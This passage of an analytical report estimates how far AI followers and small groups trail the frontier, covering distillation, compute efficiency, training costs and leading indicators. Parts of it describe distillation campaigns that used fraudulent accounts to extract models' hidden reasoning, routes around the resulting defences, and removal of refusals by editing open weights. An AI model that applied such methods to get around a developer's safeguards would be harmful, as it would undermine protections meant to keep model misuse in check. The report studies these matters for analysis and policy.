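To estimate how much less compute distillation requires, Ho compares the students with ordinary models that reach the same scores. The students needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. He distrusts such a large difference between two benchmarks, so he looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only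 part of its training, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Fogelson and colleagues assumed that the frontier's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computing power and no other advantage would be about 11 months behind. To be only four to seven months behind, it would have to cut the computing power it needs by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.4. This result depends on the assumed growth rate, and it doesn't show whether the saving comes from distillation or from something else.

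### The case against Ho

Ho calls his evidence patchy. Some of his examples measure savings in data and others in parameters, and it isn't clear how either translates into computing power. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work. He doesn't rule out followers closing the whole gap, especially if somebody finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

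The best objection to Ho's conclusion is that savings multiply. He considers the routes one at a time and finds each too weak to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. But if copying others' methods narrowed the gap by a factor of two and distillation narrowed it by a factor of four, together they would narrow it by a factor of eight. In practice the two savings probably overlap, because a follower that trains on a model's reasoning also learns something about the methods behind it.

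Some followers have also come close with a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. Kimi K2.5 needed a similarly small share of GPT-5's compute. Both Chinese models arrived months after the American ones, so they don't refute Ho, who asks whether followers can compete at the frontier itself. But they show that a tenth of the computing power can be enough to follow a few months behind.

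### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token counts below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Ho also adopts:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Main skills targeted |
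|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding with agents, tool use |

The models distilled from R1 learned from about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly collected more than 30 times as many from Claude, and DeepSeek less than half as many. If DeepSeek only trained its models to imitate this text, the text would explain little of its progress. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and a grade can be useful even if it is only a few words long.

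When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, the timing of Anthropic's releases affected what training data MiniMax could collect.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Tom's Hardware reports that several of China's leading labs deny that their progress came from it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

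The ministry is right that distillation is common. Lambert, who helps build Olmo, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally do. But this doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Toner describes the breach as contractual.

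Anthropic identified the companies from account and network records that it hasn't published. It also competes with them and advocates export controls. But OpenAI and Google have separately reported similar campaigns, so Chinese developers probably did collect outputs from American models on a large scale. Anthropic also claims that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on those outputs. That is much harder to support, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them.

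In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers the quantity of a teacher's outputs a crude measure, because researchers have often found that these outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. According to Ho, Lambert thinks that as much data as MiniMax allegedly took could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But he also thinks that a model learns to reason across many settings mainly by trial and error, so the follower has to build or buy its own training environments. For this reason, his essay on the open-closed gap calls the focus on distillation a blind spot.

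The alleged number of exchanges grew during the year. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI traced much of the operation to people linked to Moonshot, and that the requests surged on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had opened Kimi K3 to the public more than a week earlier, so the surge more likely served a later model.

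The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last few weeks of K3's training.

In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* cited people with direct knowledge who said that Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that DeepSeek had relied on it for an update of 17 October, about six weeks after Astra's release. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published logs or training data to confirm this, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

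### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced on 12 October that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, which is the company's own early estimate. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with about 13 billion of its alleged 130 billion tokens, three times what R1's students needed, while a 99% cut would have left it with about 1.3 billion, a third of what they needed.

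On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a similar improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Others can still train on a model's answers when its reasoning is hidden, but the answers are less useful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an OpenAI study in which student models given the exact reasoning generally did better on cyber security tests than those given summaries. The advantage remained after further reinforcement learning.

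Blocked developers can also look for another model to distill. *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have turned to Google's Gemini 4 models, but that developers there say the gains have been limited so far. An earlier unwire.hk article cited a Chinese researcher who said that getting useful data may now take ten attempts instead of one, and that teams then have to spend more time filtering and cleaning the results.

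Anthropic expects that attackers will always look for ways around its defences and that it will have to keep responding. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company admitted it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% therefore describes only the attacks it has met so far.

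### Johan Land's borrowed lead

A developer can also reach the top of a leaderboard without training a model. In February 2026, Johan Land, an individual developer, had the highest score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 72.9%.

Land's system ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with help from Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. His software had the models try each puzzle by reasoning in words, looking at images and writing programs, and then compared their answers. GPT-5.2's best result without such software was about 54%, so Land's method added almost 19 points. It cost about $39 a puzzle, or less than $5,000 for a test of 120 puzzles, which many small groups could afford.

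On this test, then, Land's lag was zero. That doesn't mean he could have trained a model nearly as good as GPT-5.2, and he would have had nothing to run if the three companies had refused him access to their models. His lead was also short, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, scored 77% without his software.

Still, Land's contribution was real. It shows that a small group with access to the best models can sometimes get more out of them than their makers have demonstrated, so a capability may exist before a frontier company announces it. A lag computed from model releases alone doesn't account for such gains.

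### Testing how dependent a follower is

The most direct test is whether a follower keeps improving after it loses access to the leader's models. The defences of autumn 2026 have started such a test, but it is too early to know the result. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, before OpenAI announced its new defences and while Gemini 4 was about to become widely available. Models trained entirely after the restrictions will probably appear only in 2027, and even those can use data their developers collected earlier.

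When they do appear, a growing lag won't be enough to show dependence. As Tom's Hardware reports, the United States tightened its chip controls at about the same time as the companies restricted distillation, and American developers released better models. An analyst should allow for the leaders' progress by comparing how many points a year the follower gains before and after the cut-off. To separate the effect of distillation from that of chips, the analyst would need to compare the follower with another Chinese developer that faces the same chip shortage but never relied much on American models' outputs. If the two slow down equally, chips are the more likely cause.

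Another test is to look at skills that the teacher model withholds. The Decoder did this when it linked Kimi K3's weak ExploitBench results to the lack of attack work in Claude's answers. The explanation is plausible, but a low score on a withheld skill isn't enough to establish it. The student model should also trail the teacher by more on that skill than on equally difficult skills that the teacher shares.

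CAISI's July results allow that comparison for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was about 36 points behind on ExploitBench and 38 points behind on PortBench, which consists of ordinary programming that Claude has no reason to refuse. Open models are also far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, according to Lambert, though nobody withholds those skills. GLM-5.2's weakness in cyber attacks looks like part of a general weakness on hard, unfamiliar work. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the results show no sign of an extra gap where Claude's answers were missing.

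The test also fails if the follower gets the skill from another model. GLM-5.3 built attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, but this may not show that Zhipu developed the skill independently. CNN Chile reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu distilled cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, and switched to an older Claude and another company's model when Fable 5's safeguards got in the way. Before treating a skill as withheld, an analyst has to check that it was unavailable from every model the follower could plausibly have distilled.

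Finally, an analyst can check whether the follower ever leads, since a developer can't copy an ability from a model that doesn't have it yet. On Epoch AI's general index, no Chinese model had taken the lead by the end of 2025. Followers do lead on single tests, as Kimi K3 did on front-end code, but some of those wins are luck. A model trained on another model's outputs can also beat it on a narrow task, through more training on that task or by learning from several models. A first place is better evidence of independent progress if it holds up on fresh questions and concerns a kind of task that no earlier model could do. A new method that the leaders then adopt, such as DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, is also stronger evidence than a lead on a single test.

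No single test is enough to measure catch-up. Land was first on ARC-AGI-2, but his system would have stopped working if he had lost access to the frontier models it used. A developer that copied every method from published papers would never be first, but it could carry on without access to anybody's model.

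## What a small group can build or run on its own budget

Johan Land was able to top a leaderboard for less than $5,000 because three companies had already paid to train the models he used. How far a small group is behind the frontier depends on how much of the work others have already done. The leading open-weight developers are a poor guide to what a small group could do alone.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mozilla's set-up for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators, the processors that run AI models. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) prices one common accelerator, Nvidia's H100, at $25,000 or more. At that price, 64 of them would cost at least $1.6 million, excluding servers and networking. Z.ai's sales were only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI reports that the stock market valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it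 listed in Hong Kong that January. Unlike a university lab, a company with that valuation can raise billions of dollars for chips.

A small group may be able to *run* a model, getting answers from weights that somebody else trained; *adapt* it, changing those weights with further training; or *train one from scratch*, starting with random weights. Running costs the least and training from scratch by far the most, so the same group's lag behind the frontier can be very different for each.

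### Running somebody else's model

Memory is the main limit on running a model. If each parameter takes up four bits, a billion parameters fill half a gigabyte. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that sells for under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 30 billion parameters and the text it is working on. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so holding them would take 49 of these cards.

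In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one such card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's data allow a check with the threshold clock, which counts from the first closed model to reach the same score:

| Test | Best model for one card | First closed model as good | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74) | o1 (75) | 7.3 months |
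| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B (82) | o1 (84) | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3 30B-A3B (53) | o3-mini (55) | 5.9 months |
| Arena | Qwen3 30B-A3B (1,382) | o1 (1,398) | 7.8 months |

These lags are near the low end of Epoch's range, partly because a lag is shortest on the day a model comes out. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. At the end of October 2026, Epoch's list of its work on open models included no update to this finding, which is more than a year old.

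Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports newer figures from Mozilla. On 1 September 2026, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6, apparently on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was 10 points below the top score. The best that fitted on one processor scored 40, which was 23 points below it.

Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the one-server model lagged behind closed models. By yaroslavvb's count, GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51 points, in March 2026. If the two versions of the index are comparable, the one-server model was at most about six months behind. The one-processor model was probably further behind, but the published figures don't show when a closed model first reached 40 points.

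"One processor" can also mean a chip with much more memory than a gaming card. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Inkling-Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. It fits on a single Nvidia B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, almost six times what an RTX 5090 gaming card has. Mozilla's score of 40 may therefore be too high for a group that owns only a gaming card.

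A group that can't buy the hardware can still pay a hosting company to run Kimi K3. Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag applies to models hosted this way. A hospital that can't let patient records leave the building needs its own machines, and so does an attacker who wants to hide his activity from a host. For them, the relevant lag is that of the best model their own hardware can run.

### Adapting it

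Adapting a model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores several working values for each one. That is about half a terabyte for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. Methods that need less memory train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, so a group that can run a model can often adapt it a little.

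The best-known cheap adaptation is s1-32B, which researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and Ai2 published in January 2025. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The final run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost about $14 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

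In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and s1-32B scores 59.6%. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 60% in September 2024, so the researchers were 4.6 months behind on this test. A later version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and scored 63.6%. The 4.6-month lag mostly measures how far Alibaba's model, with some help from Google's, trailed the frontier, and without those models the researchers would have been years behind.

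Further training can also fail to help. DeepHermes 3, which the start-up Nous Research made from a Mistral model, scores 38% on GPQA Diamond in the same data, compared with 46% for Mistral's own version. The comparison may be unfair to Nous, because DeepHermes can answer with or without extended reasoning and the data don't record which setting the testers used.

A small group that wants a model without safeguards can adapt an open-weight model instead of training its own. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards, for example by editing the weights so that it stops refusing requests.

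### How quickly training gets cheaper

A group that trains from scratch benefits when reaching an existing capability takes less computing power. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the factor by which that requirement falls each year. If the factor is 6, a result that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations this year will take 10²⁴ next year.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate of efficiency gains in image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the computing power, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

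For language models, a common figure is a factor of about 3 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes it from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training. Developers have since improved models a great deal in later stages of training, especially by teaching them to reason, so 3 is probably too low for recent models.

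In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 from the capability scores behind the ECI. They assume that capability depends on training compute F in this way:

- capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family b stays the same, so the differences in capability give k.
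2. Use that k to work out b for the other models, and measure how fast b rises at the frontier.
3. Divide the yearly rise in b by k, and raise e to that power.

On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. The estimate of k is the weak point because it comes from only 12 models in three families, all made by Meta. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Including uncertainty in the trend widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

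Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. This makes sense for measuring how much training methods have improved. But a small group can use another developer's model as a teacher without paying to train it, so distilled models should count when measuring how long the group must wait. Developers also often don't say whether they used distillation, so it is hard to know which models to leave out.

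### Where the factor of 60 comes from

It is also possible to measure the factor without estimating k:

1. Choose a score on an index, such as 30 points.
2. Find the first model that reached it and how much compute its training took.
3. Record each later model that reached the score with less compute than any before it.
4. Draw the best-fitting line through these records, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Its slope gives the yearly factor.
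5. Repeat for other scores and combine the results.

For models from March 2023 to September 2025, Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis index give a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the slopes gives nearly 60, and the difference is largely due to the 45-point score level. The factor there is about 30,000 a year, which can't be a real rate of progress. Without that level, the average is about 25.

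The 45-point line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute in early 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to Epoch's estimates. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used more compute than necessary, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week. A few wasteful models like this do not explain the high factors in general, although critics suspected they did. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls only to 44 and the median stays at 16.

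Other objections are stronger. Newer models have had more practice on the benchmarks in the index, so some of their apparent efficiency may not carry over to other work. Many also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores without more training compute but makes each answer cost more. If a developer saves on training by making the model more expensive to run, the factor overstates the benefit to a small group.

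A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a factor of about 40 a year. But Alibaba trained the smaller model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and the comparison leaves out the compute for those, so a group without such models to learn from couldn't have done the same.

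Ho and colleagues tried the direct method too, in an appendix. They got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and considered the method less reliable than their main one. Prices also point to a lower figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. This is only a loose check, because it uses prices for running models rather than training costs.

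The cost of training from scratch has also been tested directly at a small scale. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the company's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, he reported that his open-source project nanochat could train a model of the same quality for about $73. That is a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the benefit of better chips. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Ho and colleagues note that compute requirements may fall faster for large models than for small ones. Still, this result is a reason not to apply a factor of 60 to a group that works alone.

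For planning, a factor of 3 to 6 seems reasonable for a group that trains without anyone else's models, and a factor of 10 to 20 for a group that can use strong models to produce its training data. There is little evidence for either range.

### How long a small group has to wait

Suppose that training a frontier model takes R times as much compute as a group can afford, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the requirement has fallen by g^t. The group can afford the model when g^t equals R, so:

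- waiting time in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

| Shortfall (R) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

A group with $100,000 for its final training run can rent 50,000 hours on an H100 at $2 an hour. That is enough for about 7 × 10²² operations at 40% of the chip's top speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 80 times as many, so a group that wants to match it with this budget is in the second row. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 900 times as many, which is close to the last row.

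The wait is measured from when the frontier developer trains the model, so it includes time that has already passed. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. At a factor of 6 per year, a group that is 80-fold short could match it about two and a half years later, in mid-2028.

The formula assumes that the group's compute stays the same. A group with a fixed dollar budget can buy more compute each year as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying g by 1.3 shortens the 100-fold wait from 4.2 years to 3.4 at the slowest rate, but hardly changes it at the fastest.

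The waits also apply only to a group that is as efficient as the best developers. At each score level, the direct method counts only the models that needed the least compute, and well-funded companies made most of them. A university lab that needs three times as much compute as Alibaba for the same result has a shortfall three times as large. If the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, this adds a year to the lab's wait.

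### Why the wait keeps growing

Falling costs let the group match any particular model eventually, but meanwhile the frontier moves on. Suppose frontier training compute grows by a factor of G each year while the group's stays the same. After t years, the shortfall is R × G^t. Putting that into the first formula gives:

- waiting time for a frontier model trained in year t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g) + t × ln(G) ÷ ln(g)

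Each year therefore adds ln(G) ÷ ln(g) to the forward-looking lag. The growth that Fogelson and colleagues assumed in spending (threefold a year) and in chips makes G about 4. Recent spending has grown at least that fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, though this covers all their computing and not only training. With a G of 4 and a 100-fold shortfall today:

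| Yearly factor (g) | Wait for today's frontier | Added each year | Wait for the frontier of three years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 0.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 0.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.3 years | 2.1 years |

The last column gives the wait from the day the future model appears. Even at a factor of 60, the wait almost doubles in three years. A higher g slows this growth but can't stop it while G is above 1. The wait stops growing only if the group's compute grows as fast as the frontier's.

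A group with a fixed dollar budget still falls further behind. Better chips help the group as well as the leader, so the shortfall grows about threefold a year instead of fourfold. The wait then grows by about 0.8 years each year at a factor of 3, and by 0.3 years at a factor of 60.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The yearly factor stays constant and is the same for small and large training runs.
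- Frontier compute keeps growing at the same rate, although shortages of chips, power or money could slow it.
- The group learns the new methods as soon as they exist. If leading companies keep them secret, g is lower for everyone else.
- Compute is the only obstacle. In practice the group also needs data and people who know how to use it.

If frontier spending stopped growing, the wait would stop getting longer, but the fixed-budget group would still have to wait out the shortfall that had built up by then.

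### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Gundlach and his co-authors compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much every year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both. They measure each model by its loss, the error in predicting unseen text, and use this formula:

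- loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is effective compute. No model can get below 1.7, so what matters is how far each developer is above that floor. Their formula gives these results:

| Years from the start | Fixed budget: loss above the floor | Growing budget: loss above the floor | Gap in loss | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
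| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks because the leader has almost no error left to remove. The lag in time keeps growing, as in Fogelson and colleagues' example, so the two conclusions don't conflict.

Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether users can notice tiny differences in loss, which is again a question of whether to use a bounded or an unbounded measure. Gundlach and his co-authors admit that a very small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in skill. For example, arithmetic makes up a small part of ordinary text, so a model can predict text well on average and still be bad at arithmetic. In competitions, a slightly better player may win most of the time. They are also unsure whether their argument applies when models learn by trial and error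 instead of from human text, as they now do when developers train them to reason.

Their real-world evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the gap to the best model on MMLU-Pro had shrunk. But when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive.

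The argument is stronger for running models than for training them. In the running-cost version of their analysis, a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large every year. Training a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the compute, so the user gains quickly on the frontier and can eventually run the best model. That closes the gap completely, which a developer training alone on a fixed budget can't do, but it requires somebody to publish the best model's weights or sell access to it.

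Rules based on training compute become less effective as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* points to the European Union's focus on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold two years later with 2.8 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. The new model would be well behind the frontier, but the EU presumably cared about what a model could do and not only about its rank.

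### What a cheap training run leaves out

News reports often quote a very low training cost as evidence that a small team has caught up. The figure usually covers one run on rented processors:

| Model | Quoted cost | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, GPT-2 level (2026) | $73 | one run from scratch | developing the code, preparing the data, staff |
| s1-32B (2025) | $14 | final adaptation | Alibaba's base model, Gemini's answers, experiments, staff |
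| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | $294,000 | reinforcement learning and related training | the DeepSeek-V3 base model, earlier research, staff |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | about $2.75 million | all stages of training | smaller test models, data work, staff |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $5.6 million | one full training run | earlier research, test runs, staff |

The base model is by far the largest cost that the $14 figure for s1-32B omits. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. With the same H100s and rental price as before, that would cost around $5 million. The $14 run only adapted this existing model, so it is good evidence of what adaptation costs but doesn't show that anyone could train such a model from scratch for that amount.

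Experiments can also cost far more than the final run. To check whether 1,000 well-chosen questions were enough, the s1 researchers also trained a model on all 59,000 they had collected. That run took 394 processor-hours, compared with seven for the published model. It still cost less than $1,000, but a group that trains larger models may have to pay for dozens of such experiments before finding a recipe that works.

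DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure is also based on renting 2.8 million processor-hours at $2 each, whereas DeepSeek had built up a large cluster of its own. A team with $5.6 million that tried to repeat the whole project, including the earlier research, would run out of money long before the final training run.

Olmo 3 is a better guide to what training in the open costs. Ai2 based its cost figure on 56 days with 1,024 H100s, from the start of pre-training to the finished reasoning model. Ai2 is a non-profit but has far more staff and computing power than a typical university lab. It also relied on other developers' models to produce some of the training data.

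A hypothetical group has $1.15 million for a year. It pays five researchers $150,000 each and spends $300,000 on experiments and failed runs, which leaves $100,000 for the final run. If the group compares its whole budget with the quoted cost of another developer's final run, it will underestimate its shortfall by a factor of 11.5. The waiting-time formula then gives a wait that is 1.4 years too short if the annual factor is 6, and 2.2 years too short if it is 3.

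## Watching inputs and keeping a running estimate

A group that knows its own budget can estimate its wait before it trains anything. Outsiders can try to make a similar estimate for a company by watching leading indicators, such as what it is buying, whom it is hiring and whose models it can use.

The lead times in this table are rough judgements, based on how long each stage of training takes:

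| Input | How early it may move | How well outsiders can measure it | For small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power owned or rented | six months to two years | rough estimates, because much of it is hidden | only grants and rental prices |
| Spending on experiments | a few months to a year | from company accounts, if there are any | almost never published |
| Chip supply and export rules | a year or more | exact dates, uncertain effects | most rules don't reach them |
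| Staff movements | a year or more | partly, from public profiles | one person can matter, but nobody keeps count |
| Published methods | weeks to months | well, except for secret ones | the same papers as everyone else |
| Access to frontier outputs | weeks to months | mainly by the companies that own the models | anyone can buy some access |

Computing power is probably the most useful of the six, but estimates of it differ. Parrack gives the United States about nine times as much as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a ratio of 16 between the two countries' leading developers, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. An analyst can turn such a ratio into months:

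- lag in months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute)

If growth is 11.4-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues assumed, a ratio of nine corresponds to a lag of 11 months and a ratio of 16 to a lag of 14 months. IFP calculates a lag of about 13 months from its ratio and estimates that distillation recovers half of that, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to the lag on benchmarks. The match is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce and suspects that followers also save time in other ways, such as buying training data after its price falls.

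Much of China's computing power is also hard to count. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that chips rented abroad make up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By the same formula, losing the rented chips would eventually add about 1.4 months to the country's lag, and losing both would add about three months. If a company that rents most of its chips abroad lost 80% of its computing power, it would fall eight months further behind.

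A rise in computing power can also be misleading. In early November 2026, Chinese companies expecting tighter rules asked data centres abroad to reserve Nvidia chips for them, while traders in China stockpiled smuggled ones, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A quarterly count would show this as growth, though the companies may only have been buying early. A developer's chips may also be unsuitable for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors.

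Spending on experiments is harder to interpret because it rises both when a company has promising ideas and when its ideas keep failing. Counting only the big pre-training runs would miss most of the leaders' compute use. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training stages would rise from 5% to 55%.

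Access to frontier outputs can change fastest, but the figures on it come from the companies trying to prevent copying. If Anthropic detects fewer suspicious exchanges, the copiers may have stopped or become better at hiding. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide its actions, so a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see every file it edits and every test it runs.

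Anyone tracking a follower should record its own inputs separately from those it gets from the leader's country. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count domestic chips, talent and data as homegrown, and smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments as derived from the United States. The inputs derived from the United States may shrink if American companies slow down or cut off access, so the current lag doesn't predict the lag after a slowdown.

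### Signs that people misread as catching up

Qian lists six reasons people give for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Three of them, talent, electricity and data, are supposed to speed up its progress later. The other three are commercial success, the popularity of its open-weight models and the spread of AI through its economy. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture.

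Talent is a good example. Well-known researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also puts pay at leading Chinese developers at about an eighth of the American level. Epoch AI puts the gap for junior researchers at only about two- to fourfold, before adjusting for living costs. The difference between these estimates suggests that the pay gap has been measured only loosely.

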